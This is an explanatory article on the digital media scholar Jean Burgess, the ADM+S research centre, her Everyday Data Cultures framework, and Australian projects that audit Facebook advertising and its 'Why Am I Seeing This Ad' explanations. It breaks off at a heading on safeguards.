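# Jean Burgess, the ADM+S Centre and research on everyday automation

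## Burgess's role and how the centre works

Jean Burgess is a digital media scholar at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. Since August 2020 she has also been Associate Director of ADM+S, a national research centre that RMIT University hosts in Melbourne. Its full name is the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. ARC stands for the Australian Research Council, a federal body that awards competitive grants to university researchers. The centre studies what happens when software makes, or helps to make, decisions that people used to make. According to ADM+S's *Annual Report 2025*, its mission is to connect universities with industry, government and community groups so that these systems become "responsible, ethical and inclusive".

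Automated decision-making is the use of software, from simple rules to machine learning, to make or shape decisions about people. These decisions can be small. For example, software often determines whether a news website gives a reader another free article or asks them to subscribe. A platform is an online service that hosts other people's activity and sorts it by algorithm. On TikTok, for example, users make the videos and software picks which one each viewer sees next. To do this, the software needs a record of what viewers have watched before. Scholars call this record-making datafication, which means turning everyday activity into data that organisations collect and act on. When someone skips a song on Spotify just to hear a different one, the skip also becomes data about their taste.

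### Burgess's career

Burgess studied popular media before she turned to automation. According to her QUT staff profile, she studied arts and music at the University of Queensland, then took a doctorate at QUT. From 2010 to 2012 she held a research fellowship to map what Australians were creating and sharing on online social networks, and she later worked on how people use social media during natural disasters. She has co-written books on YouTube, with Joshua Green, and on Twitter, with Nancy Baym. *Everyday Data Cultures* (2022), written with three ADM+S colleagues, continues this interest in what ordinary users do.

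She also had experience running large research groups. ADM+S's *Jean Burgess* lists her as deputy director of an earlier ARC centre, on creative industries and innovation, from 2011 to 2014. She was the founding director of QUT's Digital Media Research Centre from 2015 to 2020. She then became both Associate Director of ADM+S and convenor of its QUT "node", the centre's word for its group of researchers at one university. Since 2024 she has also directed the QUT GenAI Lab, which works on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code).

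Outside the centre, Burgess has been elected president of the Australian Academy of the Humanities, the country's learned society for subjects such as history, languages and cultural studies. QUT announced this in late 2026 in *Distinguished Professor Jean Burgess elected President*. The Academy made her a Fellow in 2021, and ADM+S (2025) reported in November 2025 that she had become a member of its governing council. She follows the historian Stephen Garton, whose term, according to the Academy's *Council*, began with his election in November 2023 and ends in 2026. The exact date of her election is unclear, but November 2026 would fit that cycle. The Academy's presidents have served three years each since 2011, so her term will probably run until 2029.

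### The director and the associate director

Julian Thomas, a professor of media and communication at RMIT, is the sole director of ADM+S. He and Burgess co-chair its executive committee, which, according to ADM+S's *Executive Committee*, oversees staffing, membership, budgets, conferences and training. This is probably why the Academy calls Burgess "co-Chair" of the centre.

Their research duties are easier to tell apart. Thomas leads the centre's program on institutions. His own work covers the history of communication technologies, internet regulation and digital inclusion (who can get online, afford it and use it well). Burgess co-leads the program on data. ADM+S's *Chief Investigators*, a directory of the centre's senior researchers, lists Mark Andrejevic of Monash University as another lead of that program, and ADM+S has also listed Anthony McCosker of Swinburne University in that role.

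Burgess also co-leads the News and Media focus area, with James Meese of RMIT. Axel Bruns, a QUT professor who studies public debate on social media, represented the area in the early years and is still a chief investigator in it. He presented its range of projects at ADM+S's *News and Media Symposium* (2021), the centre's first big public event. Meese spoke on the same panel as an associate investigator, one rank below chief investigator.

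Bruns credited Burgess at that event with leading the work on how the public talks about algorithms and AI, and with joint work on data ethics with Thomas and others. In her own contribution to the panel, Burgess partly objected to the emphasis on misinformation. She accepted that researchers had good reason to concentrate on it during a pandemic, but argued that the media, as well as carrying information, are how people come to understand the world and give it meaning. On this view, studying only whether recommendation algorithms spread falsehoods would miss most of what people use them for.

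### How the centre is put together

ADM+S has two sets of divisions, and most of its researchers belong to both. UNSW's *Automated Decision-Making and Society* lists four research programs (People, Data, Machines and Institutions) and four focus areas (News and Media, Mobilities, Social Services and Health). The programs group research by the kind of thing studied, while the focus areas group it by the part of life where that thing is found. For instance, research on the records used by a hospital's scheduling software would fall under both Data and Health.

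The staff come from media studies and other humanities, law, the social sciences, and computer and data science. UNSW counts nine member universities, although its *ARC Automated Decision Making + Society* gives the number as eight. Nine looks right, since the chief investigators work at nine Australian universities.

Thomas explained to the ADM+S symposium why the centre brings together lawyers, anthropologists and computer scientists. He said new decision-making technologies tend to produce "both spectacular successes and spectacular failures", and the centre wants to reduce the risk of the failures. It treats the systems as social as well as technical. On this account, outcomes depend on how machines interact with people and how data interacts with institutions, so an expert who looks only at the code will miss some of the causes. Bruns said more bluntly that such systems are "too important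 to be left to the technologists alone".

News came first because it was already so heavily automated. Thomas went through the whole business. Search engines and automated discovery tools find stories, and other software writes some of them. Recommender systems rank them for each reader, which was once an editor's job. Automated moderation handles readers' comments, automated markets sell the advertising, and paywall software manages pricing. A newspaper may still employ journalists at several of these stages, but few of them now depend on people alone.

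Thomas described the next part of the plan as a bet that lessons from one area would carry over to another. His example was content moderation, the screening and removal of what users post. Knowing how platforms moderate might change how people think about similar tools in dealings between citizens and government. Meese's talk suggests how that could work. He asked whether platforms could bring due process and transparency into decisions about borderline material, which may or may not break their rules. Someone whose benefit claim a computer has rejected similarly needs a reason for the decision and a way to contest it. The comparison has limits because a government has legal duties to its citizens that a company does not have to its users, which is one reason to involve lawyers in the research.

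The centre has kept its original four focus areas but has since added larger "Signature Projects", many of which span more than one area. It had launched nine new ones by the time it released its report on 2024. The centre's publishing series *Voices of Asia* and a project on the regulation of AI are both labelled with all four areas. The change makes sense for generative AI in particular, because the same chatbot can draft a news story and a patient letter, and a project confined to one area would cover only some of its effects.

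Burgess co-leads the Generative Authenticity project with McCosker, Michael Richardson of UNSW and the computer scientist Christopher Leckie of the University of Melbourne. It examines how people and institutions can tell whether a voice, image or document is what it appears to be. She is also a chief investigator on two projects led by colleagues, one on how organisations use generative AI and the other on the skills people need to deal with it.

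### Money and time

Commonly cited figures put the centre's total funding at A$71.1 million, including A$31.8 million from the Australian Research Council. If these are right, more than half of the money comes from elsewhere. ADM+S's *2024 Annual Report released* (2025) reported A$14.4 million in new investment.

Accounts differ on whether the centre's funding ends in 2026 or 2027, but 2027 is better supported. UNSW gives that year, and the centre, established in 2020, refers to its "seven-year life", which would also end in 2027. One of its survey projects also has a round of data collection scheduled for 2026–27.

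ADM+S is close to the end of its term, and it is unclear what, if anything, will replace it. Some of the research does not depend on the main grant. Burgess has separate competitive grants for a study of Australians' experiences of TikTok, which began in 2024, and for one on generative AI in academic writing and publishing, which began in 2025. The Australian Government funds a three-year project on digital inclusion among First Nations people. But a shared centre is harder to replace than any single project, because separate grants give a lawyer in Sydney and a media scholar in Brisbane much less reason to work together.

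### What partners contribute

ADM+S has many partner organisations under quite different arrangements, and some partners do a large share of the research. The digital inclusion project needs a sample that represents Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people across the country, which a university team would struggle to collect by itself, so ADM+S worked with the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Research Unit at the polling company Ipsos. The unit and local First Nations researchers carried out 1,360 surveys face to face in regional and urban sites, and the unit ran another 630 online and by phone. University researchers and First Nations co-researchers collected 807 more in 11 remote communities. The results help track progress towards a national target of equal digital inclusion for First Nations people by 2026. Burgess is not on the project team, though Thomas is.

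Voices of Asia, a series that ADM+S produces jointly with the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands, is also mainly the work of Burgess's colleagues. Haiqing Yu and Jiaxi Hou of RMIT edit it with Florian Schneider, the Leiden centre's academic director. The series is meant to bring into English the debates about technology that take place in Asian languages. The volumes will be free to read and will carry short essays and interviews, some translated directly and others adapted. Contributors will include policymakers, journalists, technologists and independent scholars. The first volume, on AI and automation, had not been published when ADM+S described the project, so for now the series is better evidence of the centre's intentions than of its results.

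Burgess co-leads Generative Authenticity, whose research team includes people from its partner organisations. Craig McCosker of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the national public broadcaster, and Wiebke Loosen of the Hans Bredow Institut, a German media research institute, are both investigators. The ABC has a practical interest in the subject because a newsroom that receives a recording of a politician has to decide, often quickly, whether to trust it. Companies now offer technical systems that they say can settle such questions. The researchers want to know what assumptions are built into those systems and whom the systems might harm if institutions adopt them widely.

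Such partnerships give researchers access they would otherwise lack, but some of the partners have a commercial stake in the findings. Telstra, a telecommunications company, supports an index of how well Australians can cope with AI, whose measures include whether people can afford access. Google Australia was a partner in the centre's research on search engines. Bruns raised the Google case at the ADM+S symposium in 2021, saying that companies can be valuable partners but that researchers still have to check independently whether what a platform tells them is correct.

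## Everyday Data Cultures and the study of ordinary experience

Burgess's research on automation starts from a complaint that scholars in her field write much more about what technology companies do to people than about how people use the technology. *Everyday Data Cultures* (Burgess, Albury and colleagues, 2022) tries to correct this, arguing that people are subject to datafication but also, within limits, work around it, resist it and turn it to their own ends. Burgess wrote the book with Kath Albury and Anthony McCosker of Swinburne and Rowan Wilken of RMIT. According to the ADM+S Centre's web page *Everyday Data Cultures*, she led the project that produced it.

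*Everyday Data Cultures* uses its title phrase to describe the ordinary ways people use, interpret and contest data and algorithms. One of its examples is a cyclist in a large Brazilian city who does not entirely trust an app's directions. She combines saved data from Strava and Google Maps with what she knows about the streets to pick her own route.

### Where the idea comes from

*Everyday Data Cultures* (Albury, Burgess and colleagues, 2021), a set of conference papers with the same title as the 2022 book, traces the idea to a talk on dating apps that Burgess gave at RMIT in April 2017, before the centre existed. Later that year, *Data cultures of mobile dating and hook-up apps* (Albury, Burgess and colleagues, 2017) gave the term "data cultures" four meanings. The first is the habits of the companies that make the apps, which explain why so many profiles have the same photo, age, gender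 and location fields. The second is the cultivation of data, since companies and users have to create, clean and combine data before anyone can use it. The third is the way dating itself comes to resemble data science. The fourth is the way users understand, exploit or resist all this in daily life, and the book is mostly about these users.

The 2017 article takes its sense of "culture" from Raymond Williams, a Welsh critic who helped found cultural studies. Scholars in that field take everyday life seriously because they think most people experience politics and argue over it there. Some of them study media audiences. After the Second World War, both propagandists and many of their critics assumed that the media could easily manipulate a mass audience, but studies of actual audiences kept finding otherwise. Burgess and her co-authors, drawing on the media scholar Sonia Livingstone, expect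 that platform users are not easily manipulated either. The comparison is imperfect, because TikTok watches each user and changes what it shows them in response, which a television station could not do.

*Everyday Data Cultures* also points out that people were turning daily life into records long before computers. In the 1930s, researchers for the British project Mass-Observation sat in Bolton pubs and timed people's drinking with a stopwatch.

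### The argument against Big Critique

The argument begins with how companies present technology. The historian David Nye wrote about the "technological sublime", the awe Americans felt for great works of engineering such as railways and bridges. The communication scholar Vincent Mosco later applied the idea to the internet boom of the 1990s. Burgess thinks Silicon Valley has inherited this way of talking, so that companies can sell even an ordinary gadget as a kind of magic.

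Many critics accept that the technology is as powerful as claimed, but object that it is evil. Burgess and her co-authors call this Big Critique, meaning urgent, polemical writing about the unprecedented power of the largest companies. Their main example is Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which argues that companies turn the traces people leave online into predictions and use these to manipulate behaviour. Burgess and her co-authors place *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary, at the populist end of Big Critique. It relies on former tech insiders to explain how platforms manipulate users. Critics who say Facebook can control what people do help it sell advertising, because such control would be very valuable to advertisers. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, calls this kind of writing "criti-hype".

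Burgess and her co-authors would start by asking what people do with the technology. Companies and critics have little reason to ask this once they agree that the technology works on people. Burgess and her co-authors align themselves with the sociologist Helen Kennedy, who argued in *Living with Data* (2018) that researchers should bring everyday experience into the study of data.

Online advertising is the main source of income for social media platforms, and many critics also treat it as the main means of manipulation. Burgess and colleagues ask what would follow if the advertisements did not work very well. The industry might then be a speculative bubble. To find out, researchers would have to study how people respond to advertisements, including people who use ad blockers.

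The ADM+S Centre's *Everyday Data Cultures* (2022) has some sympathy for the critics. It calls their urgency understandable and accepts that strong language may push companies to behave more ethically. It also counts Mark Andrejevic's *Automated Media* as Big Critique, although he works with Burgess on the centre's data program. Andrejevic hosted the podcast about *Everyday Data Cultures* and praised the book warmly.

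Nick Couldry, another critic on their list, has argued for academic critique. Carrigan (2022) quotes him describing a "major intellectual, indeed civic, battle" over datafication and asking what evidence and values critique should rest on. Couldry wants evidence too, so the disagreement may be mostly about where to look for it. Some harms to a society are not visible in any one person's daily life. Someone can ignore every advertisement, for example, and still live in a country where a few companies hold records on almost everyone.

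Burgess's argument is therefore stronger against claims that platforms control people's minds than against claims about the platforms' wealth or the data they hold. It also needs some care when applied to AI, because the book came out before generative AI became widely available in late 2022. *Everyday Data Cultures* objects to critics who assumed that AI could do what its makers said, but AI systems have since done many things that sounded like hype at the time. The book is more useful on the separate question of whether people let these systems run their lives.

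Burgess also made the case on her own in *Everyday data cultures: beyond Big Critique and the technological sublime*, a short article published in June 2022 in "Curmudgeon Corner", the opinion column of the journal *AI & Society*. It discusses how AI and automation fit into urban life, and treats the practical solutions people find as "resources of hope", a phrase that is also the title of a collection of Williams's essays.

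### Intimacies, literacies and publics

The book has a chapter on each of three areas. The chapter on intimacies is about how people come to know and trust themselves and each other through data. For a separate project on safety, Albury and McCosker had interviewed dating app users, including a bisexual trans man in a regional town with few people to date. Apps such as Tinder ask users for their gender and whom they want to meet, then use the answers to decide who sees whom. He would log in as a man looking for men, log out, and set up a different profile as a woman looking for women. This let him meet both men and women without straight people in the town seeing him on the app, which mattered for his safety because he did not want them to find out that he was trans. The workaround required him to describe himself as a woman and left the app's categories unchanged.

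In the podcast, Burgess gave the lighter example of Wrapped, the summary of what they have played that Spotify sends its users each year and encourages them to post. Some people post it to make fun of it. The count of plays is correct but a poor guide to their taste, because their top song might be a white noise track they play to stay asleep, or the one nursery rhyme that stops a child crying in the car.

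Data literacy usually means the ability to read, analyse and argue with data. The chapter on literacies discusses vernacular data literacy, the practical knowledge of data systems that people learn from use and from one another, without formal training. McCosker gave the example of gig drivers. When Uber offers a driver a ride, the driver has to weigh the fare against the time and effort it will take. Drivers in the same place work out how to do this together and pass on what they learn. Because they can pool what each has noticed, no single driver needs to understand the app's code.

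Burgess has studied this kind of knowledge herself. For one of the papers that Albury and colleagues presented in 2021, she and Bondy Kaye interviewed 23 TikTok creators, most of them jazz musicians and almost none hoping to make a career of it. The creators had theories about how the For You page, TikTok's main feed, picks videos. One sent her relatives links and told them they did not have to watch, because it was "just helping out with the algorithm". Another blamed her low view counts on hostile users, not the algorithm. Interviews like these show how people reason about a system, but not who is right. The creators also experimented with the algorithm but felt they had little control over it.

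The chapter on publics is about people who recognise themselves as a group through data and then act as one. Albury described an example from Instagram. Doulas, breastfeeding advocates, pole dancers and sex workers, who all posted pictures of unclothed bodies, noticed that responses to their posts had dropped. They suspected shadowbanning, which means hiding someone's posts without telling them, but Instagram denied it. So they posted different kinds of content and checked whether other people could see it, a home-made version of the A/B tests that companies use to compare two designs. Then, in a campaign called Everybody Visible, they chose a day to share images and tag the company's executives in them, which filled the executives' tagged-photo pages with nudes. Staff later admitted that the company had suppressed some kinds of images, for instance in search results.

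This is stronger evidence of users' power than the dating profiles or the drivers, because the users discovered something the company had denied. It is unclear whether the tests, the protest or something else led the company to admit it. Albury's account ends with the admission, which does not by itself give anyone their audience back.

### Harm in everyday life

People can use the same skills to hurt each other. Albury pointed out that an abusive household is also an everyday setting, where someone can use a smart speaker to watch or control a partner. Men who trade tips on getting more matches from dating apps also have vernacular data literacy, and some become resentful when women do not respond as expected. The book's first pages describe a police officer in Oakland who played a Taylor Swift song while a protester filmed him. He assumed that YouTube's copyright software would remove the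 video, but it spread widely.

Burgess compared the opposite view to Tolkien's books, with big tech as Mordor and everyone else living in Hobbiton, where nothing bad ever happens at home. She called this framework wrong and dangerous. A researcher who expects every threat to come from a company may overlook a controlling husband. Companies that collect more data in the name of safety can also make some people less safe. For example, a dating app that keeps its users' chats may endanger a sex worker who fears the police, or a gay man in a country where sex between men carries the death penalty.

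### Who counts as an ordinary user

Karin Bogdanova (2024), reviewing the book for the *International Journal of Communication*, found its central concept intuitive but "fuzzy". She thought it hard to say what or who counts as everyday. The book's cases include the pop star Lil Nas X, sex workers, professional data journalists and activists. She found these interesting but thought they drew attention away from the routines of ordinary users. She added that in many respects the authors were simply asking for a more anthropological approach.

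Burgess and her co-authors present the framework as a mode of attention, which answers part of this. Researchers can look for everyday practices in a pop star's career without first agreeing on a definition of everyday life. But Burgess and her co-authors also claim that ordinary people are active agents, and whom they study matters a great deal for that claim. A star has strong reasons to learn how TikTok works, and can pay people to help. Sex workers and gig drivers are closer to ordinary users, but their income may depend on an app, so they probably watch it more carefully than most. If researchers mainly collect clever workarounds, they will overestimate how much resistance there is. The book mentions people who are "just not very interested" in data and automation, and studying them would be a harder test of whether ordinary people are active agents.

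### Whether small acts change a platform's power

Bogdanova noticed that the book's chapter on literacies describes users as having only limited power to change things, while its chapter on publics describes them as having much more when they act together. The 2021 conference papers include a stronger claim, that users' tactics gradually reshape a platform's algorithms and even its policies.

Users can have effects that companies dislike, but these may not weaken the companies. The book cites a warning from Julian Thomas, the centre's director, that if enough people use ad blockers, websites that depend on advertising may fail and more activity may move onto the biggest platforms. Many small acts of resistance would then have strengthened those platforms.

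Jun Yu is similarly cautious in *A Critical View on the Domestication of Data* (2025). "Domestication" refers to how people fit a technology into their homes and habits. Yu recommends studying how people make sense of data in daily life, but argues that researchers should go beyond stories of people "taming" technology and also examine its lasting power.

On this evidence, small acts mostly change what a platform does to the person who performs them. The man with two dating profiles was safer, and the company that ran the app lost nothing. Groups can do more, as the Instagram users did, but they still cannot influence some decisions. When the Trump administration tried to force the sale of TikTok in 2020, its owner, ByteDance, made clear that it would not sell the algorithm. The creators who had spent months working out how that algorithm behaved had no say.

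In the podcast, Burgess also called for citizen science that goes beyond passive data donation, in which volunteers share records of what a platform shows them. She wants people to draw on their own experience to help researchers understand how datafication works. For instance, a Spotify user could explain that they played white noise to help them sleep, which researchers could not learn from the play count.

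### Australians and generative AI

The centre planned to use the framework to study how people take up generative AI at home, at work and in their relationships. Two recent studies by Burgess's colleagues are a useful test of the framework.

In October 2026, Swinburne researchers released the findings of a community panel they had held with Telstra, which Nickels (2026) reported in *Knowing when and when not to use AI*. The 25 participants, aged 19 to 68 and from diverse backgrounds, took part in workshops and gave written responses about how AI was entering their lives. Two thirds felt pressure either to use AI or to avoid it, and two thirds had disagreed with other people about it. Participants thought good judgement mattered more than knowing how AI works. The researchers call this judgement "AI discernment", the ability to decide when, how and whether to use AI. Most participants relied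 on informal sources such as friends, colleagues, social media and AI itself to learn about AI, much as the idea of vernacular data literacy would suggest.

But discernment is most useful to people who have a choice. An employee may correctly judge that a chatbot is the wrong tool and still have to use it because a manager insists. The participants seem to have recognised this, since they also wanted policymakers and organisations to take more responsibility for safety and to give the public a say.

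Two thirds of the 25-person panel is about 17 people. A panel of this size cannot show how common an experience is, but it can bring up experiences that researchers had not thought to ask about, and workshops give people room to explain their reasons. Dominique Carlon, who led the panel, said that people in Australia are already approaching AI with "care, curiosity and discernment". Twenty-five people are too few to establish this, and people who agree to attend workshops on AI may well be more thoughtful about it than most. The team will use the findings to inform a national study.

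Lupton and Bailey-Charteris (2026), in *‘You can’t put the cat back in the bag once it’s out’*, carried out exploratory qualitative research in mid-2025 on what Australian adults knew about generative AI, how they used it and how they imagined its future. Nearly all the participants had tried it. The Australian National University's (ANU) *AI Adoption in Australia* draws on a nationally representative survey from late 2025, and ANU's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of more than 3,500 adults had ever used it. ANU produced that report in partnership with Google. The difference is a good reason not to treat "nearly all" in a small study as an estimate for the population.

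The participants regarded generative AI as mundane software that was useful for saving time on routine tasks. Most knew that it often got things wrong and that they had to check its answers, but this did not seem to bother them much. This is what one would expect from Burgess's argument about the technological sublime, since people who use a tool every day have little reason to find it magical. But Lupton and Bailey-Charteris also found that people felt powerless to avoid generative AI when technology companies, and sometimes employers and universities, were so determined to promote it. That finding fits Zuboff's and Couldry's accounts at least as well as it fits Burgess's.

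## Observing platforms from outside

People can describe how a platform seems to treat them, but they cannot see what it shows anyone else. This is a particular problem with advertising. When a bookmaker advertises in a newspaper, every reader gets the same page, and a regulator can look it up years later. On Facebook, only the people Facebook's software selects will see the advertisement, and it is gone once they scroll past. If most of those people were heavy gamblers, they could not tell from their own feeds, and outsiders could not tell either.

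Companies including Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have responded with ad libraries, which are searchable public collections of advertisements. Carah, Hayden and colleagues (2024), in *Observing “tuned” advertising on digital platforms*, describe an audit of Meta, Google, TikTok, Snapchat and X, none of which offered a lasting public archive with details of targeting, reach and spending. They also doubt that a complete library would be enough, because it would encourage researchers to look for bad advertisements one at a time, when the harm may come from how often one person sees them and in what order. They want observability, which means that outsiders can see how a platform behaves across many users and over time.

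### The Australian Ad Observatory

ADM+S researchers launched the Australian Ad Observatory in October 2021 to make Facebook's advertising observable in this sense. The observatory relies on data donated by volunteers. Mark Andrejevic leads it, and Burgess is one of its chief investigators and co-wrote its main reports.

A volunteer installs a browser plugin and can choose to answer questions about their age, gender, postcode, education, income and politics. The project files the answers under a random key and does not connect them to the person's Facebook profile. As the volunteer scrolls through Facebook, the plugin copies each advertisement and its metadata, including the reasons Meta has recorded for showing it. Volunteers can review their collected advertisements on a personal dashboard.

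The researchers have a separate dashboard that pools everyone's donations. Software reads the text inside images and picks out logos, so a researcher could search for a beer brand and see which age groups its advertisements reached in a given month.

*Exploring Facebook's "Why Am I Seeing This Ad" Feature* (Angus, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) reports that by February 2023, 1,817 participants had contributed more than 760,000 observations of over 330,000 different advertisements. An observation is one appearance of an advertisement in someone's feed. *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report* (Angus, Obeid and colleagues, 2024) gives 1,945 sign-ups by December 2022 and 2,012 by March 2023. The December figure is higher than the 1,817 reported for February, so the two documents probably count participants differently.

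Many of those who signed up contributed little or nothing. About a third never donated an advertisement, apparently because Facebook gave them a version of its page that the plugin could not read. Facebook has long tried to stop outside software from recognising its advertisements, and its efforts had already hampered projects at New York University and the news organisation ProPublica that partly inspired the Australian one. Among those who did donate, more than a thousand people gave between one and 1,000 observations each, while one participant gave 25,788. Totals for the whole collection therefore disproportionately reflect a few heavy users.

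The volunteers also differ from the public. Many joined after the ABC covered the project in April and May 2022, and like the ABC's online audience they tend to be older, more educated and further to the left than other Australians. The sample has too few women under 45 and too many men over 55. Angus and colleagues point out that researchers can correct for some of this statistically. But the plugin works only on desktop and laptop computers, so it misses what people saw on their phones, and researchers can't recover that with statistics.

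The collection is more useful for showing that something happens than for estimating how often. An illegal gambling advertisement is evidence even if only one volunteer saw it. According to ADM+S's *The Australian Ad Observatory Project*, the donations have supported ABC stories on illegal gambling advertisements and scams, as well as research on alcohol advertising and on companies that exaggerate how green they are.

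### Testing Meta's explanations

Since 2014, Facebook users have been able to click on an advertisement and ask why they are seeing it. Meta first presented this feature, "Why Am I Seeing This Ad?", as a way to get more relevant advertisements, but by 2023 it was presenting it as a way to make the company more accountable. Burgess and Nicholas Carah of the University of Queensland tested how well it does this in a study published in 2024 with Daniel Angus, Abdul Obeid and Andrejevic. They thought that a good explanation should be accurate and meaningful, and that users should be able to act on it.

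They began with the walkthrough method, which Burgess had set out with Ben Light and Stefanie Duguay. A researcher goes through an app screen by screen, as a user would, and documents each step. Working this slowly makes it easier to notice things that people normally do without thinking. For three days in January 2023, Burgess and Carah each recorded the first ten advertisements they saw in Facebook on a computer, in the Facebook app and in the Instagram app. This gave them 180 advertisements, each with its explanation, from 121 advertisers.

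The explanations matched three products that Meta sells to advertisers. For a core audience, the advertiser describes the people it wants to reach by age, gender, location or interests. For a custom audience, the advertiser picks people it has already dealt with. Carah, for example, saw an advertisement from a local business whose marketing agency had uploaded a list containing Carah's phone number. For a lookalike audience, Meta looks for people who resemble the advertiser's existing customers. BMW used a lookalike audience to advertise an electric car.

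Of the 180 advertisements, 74% came with only a core explanation, 19% with a core and a custom explanation, and 1% with a core and a lookalike explanation. The remaining 6% probably had no explanation, because every explanation Burgess and Carah found had a core element and none combined custom with lookalike.

One core explanation came with an advertisement for the Queensland Performing Arts Centre in Brisbane. It gave two reasons, that the user was 18 or older and that they were in Australia. Both were true, but a Brisbane theatre would waste most of its money if it advertised to every adult in the country. The venue may have chosen a narrower audience that Meta did not disclose. Or it may have given Meta only the broad criteria and left machine learning to narrow the audience, by showing the advertisement to some people, tracking who clicked and targeting similar people. In that case the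 explanation left out the process that had selected the user.

Burgess and her co-authors could not tell which of these had happened, although the venue could presumably have told them what settings it chose. Their larger point is that Meta's software keeps adjusting who sees an advertisement whichever product the advertiser buys, so in practice every audience becomes something like a lookalike audience. Carah and colleagues call this "tuned" advertising, to distinguish it from advertising aimed at a fixed list of characteristics.

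Some explanations seemed to be wrong. Carah saw an advertisement for a brand of children's shoes, supposedly because Carah had interacted with the brand's Facebook or Instagram page. Carah was sure this had not happened, but had bought the shoes in a department store and discussed them with a partner on Messenger, which Meta also owns. The researchers had no way to check Carah's suspicions, and treated them as an example of the theories that ordinary users form as part of their vernacular data literacy.

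They then compared ten of their own advertisements with the data behind the interface, which the Ad Observatory had collected. They looked for the same patterns in all 789,557 observations it held by then. In 40% of these, Meta recorded only age, gender and location as reasons. Another 27% added interests, and custom and lookalike audiences together accounted for 20%. The interests most often attached to men included camping, investment and technology, and those most often attached to women included beauty, yoga and interior design. An advertiser could therefore reach mostly men without mentioning gender by choosing interests such as camping and investment, and so could software that learned to use them.

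This led to the study's other main conclusion, that explaining one advertisement to one person reveals no pattern across people. Suppose a man sees a job advertisement and learns that the employer wanted to reach adults in Australia. He cannot learn from this that hardly any women saw it, and the women who missed it have no advertisement to click on for an explanation. Burgess and her co-authors wanted Meta to publish the audience each advertiser asked for and the audience that saw the advertisement. A regulator could then work out whether the employer or the software was responsible for the gap.

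The 74% figure describes only what two media researchers in Brisbane saw over three days, and they cannot represent Facebook's users. The Ad Observatory's much larger collection showed a similar pattern, but its volunteers were a skewed group. The collection is also a limited check because the reasons on the screen and in the metadata both come from Meta, so they can agree and still leave out the same thing. The study is strong evidence that the explanations are incomplete, but it could not establish what a complete explanation would contain. Burgess and Angus declared that they had advised Meta, although the findings are unflattering to the company.

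### Independent tests

Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why Am I Still Seeing This*, tested whether users can act on what Meta tells them about the advertisements they see. Both researchers were at Princeton and had no part in the Australian project. They randomly assigned participants to click "See less" for advertisements about either parenting or body weight control, and collected the advertisements and explanations they received before and after. Clicking did not significantly reduce the number of advertisements on that topic, and it worked less well for some people whose demographics were associated with the topic. Participants could not learn from the explanations why they were still seeing the advertisements.

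Random assignment makes this a better test of cause and effect than a walkthrough, although it covered only two topics. Most explanations for local advertisements did not mention local targeting, a finding that closely resembles the case of the Brisbane theatre. Castleman and Korolova suspect the cause is Meta's move towards AI systems that find an audience without detailed instructions from the advertiser. Burgess and her co-authors suspected the same, but neither team could look inside the system to confirm it.

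Meta has since changed its explanations. *A Year Under the DSA*, a 2026 study by Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, analysed 48,511 explanations that volunteers in Germany had received on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires large platforms to explain each advertisement to the person who sees it and to keep a public record of all advertisements. In 2023, Meta began to separate what the advertiser chose from what Meta had inferred about the user. Before this change, when the explanation for an underwear advertisement cited an interest in Pride, for example, Burgess and Carah could not tell whether the company had asked for that interest or Meta's software had found it useful. But Facebook's explanations also became vaguer in other ways, dropping details such as a user's employer or education.

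Benzaamia and colleagues rated nearly all of Facebook's and Instagram's explanations as precise, meaning that they gave specific values, such as an age range or a country. This does not necessarily contradict the Australian study, because the Brisbane theatre's explanation would also count as precise by that definition. The researchers also found that Meta's public library listed only age, gender and location as targeting criteria, and attributed all of these to the advertiser.

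In their most telling experiment, the researchers bought a YouTube ad campaign, chose France as the location, left every other targeting option open and let Google's software find the audience. Google's public record then also listed demographic and contextual targeting as if they had chosen it, but as the advertiser they knew they had not. The experiment shows how an outsider could check Meta's records for the same fault, though it does not prove that they have it.

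### From one project to a national facility

Most people use social media on their phones, so the researchers built the Mobile Observation Ad Toolkit as a successor to the browser plugin. The Android app captures advertisements as they appear in Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In a study Lauren Hayden organised for her doctorate, ADM+S asked participants to run the app for two weeks and then give an interview. Such interviews go some way towards the fuller citizen science that Burgess has called for, since volunteers can help interpret what they donate.

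The toolkit is now part of a much broader project, the Australian Internet Observatory (AIO). RMIT University announced the AIO on 17 June 2024, in *New research facility to uncover how internet algorithms and AI shape our world*, as a four-year national facility under Julian Thomas. He said ADM+S researchers had seen the need for it while working on their own projects, because few reliable tools existed. These projects included the Ad Observatory and the Australian Search Experience, which used a similar plugin to study search results. The government's research infrastructure program and six universities fund the AIO.

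The *Australian Internet Observatory Project Plan* (Thomas, Angus and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into four streams: writing rules for handling data, including data about Indigenous people; training researchers; building tools to collect data; and building an online workspace to analyse it. Burgess is one of the plan's 16 authors, but Angus leads the work at QUT, and the plan's list of roles does not include her. She is therefore better described as having helped to design the observatory than as running it.

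#### Platform interfaces and user donations

The AIO collects data from both platforms and users. Some platforms offer an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software request data. Mamaev, Angus and colleagues (2026), in *Building National Research Infrastructure for Digital Platform Observability at Scale*, report that the AIO has used APIs and older archives to assemble more than 484 million posts from services including Reddit, YouTube, Bluesky and Mastodon. Researchers can search and chart these posts. Platform rules forbid the AIO from sharing the posts themselves, so it supplies their identifiers, which researchers must use to fetch the posts from the platform.

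Researchers can collect years of public posts through an API without recruiting volunteers. But the company decides what to release and can stop at any time, and Twitter restricted access in 2023. Public posts also don't show what the software put in front of each user. Data donated by users can show this, but it requires volunteers and carries greater privacy risks.

The AIO has little choice but to observe several of the most popular platforms from outside. In a survey of 105 researchers in late 2025, Mamaev and colleagues found the most interest in Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Facebook, in that order. Of these four, only YouTube is in the AIO's API collection. The survey spread through the AIO's own website and contacts, so it may overstate how many Australian researchers want to study platforms at all, but that does not affect the mismatch between the platforms they most want to study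 and those in the API collection.

People can donate data in two ways. Many platforms let users download their own history, partly because European law requires it, and the AIO helps them pass on a copy. The copy can cover months or years of activity, but only what the company chose to record. People can also install a browser extension or phone app that captures their screen, which records what they saw, but only from the day they install it.

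#### Safeguards

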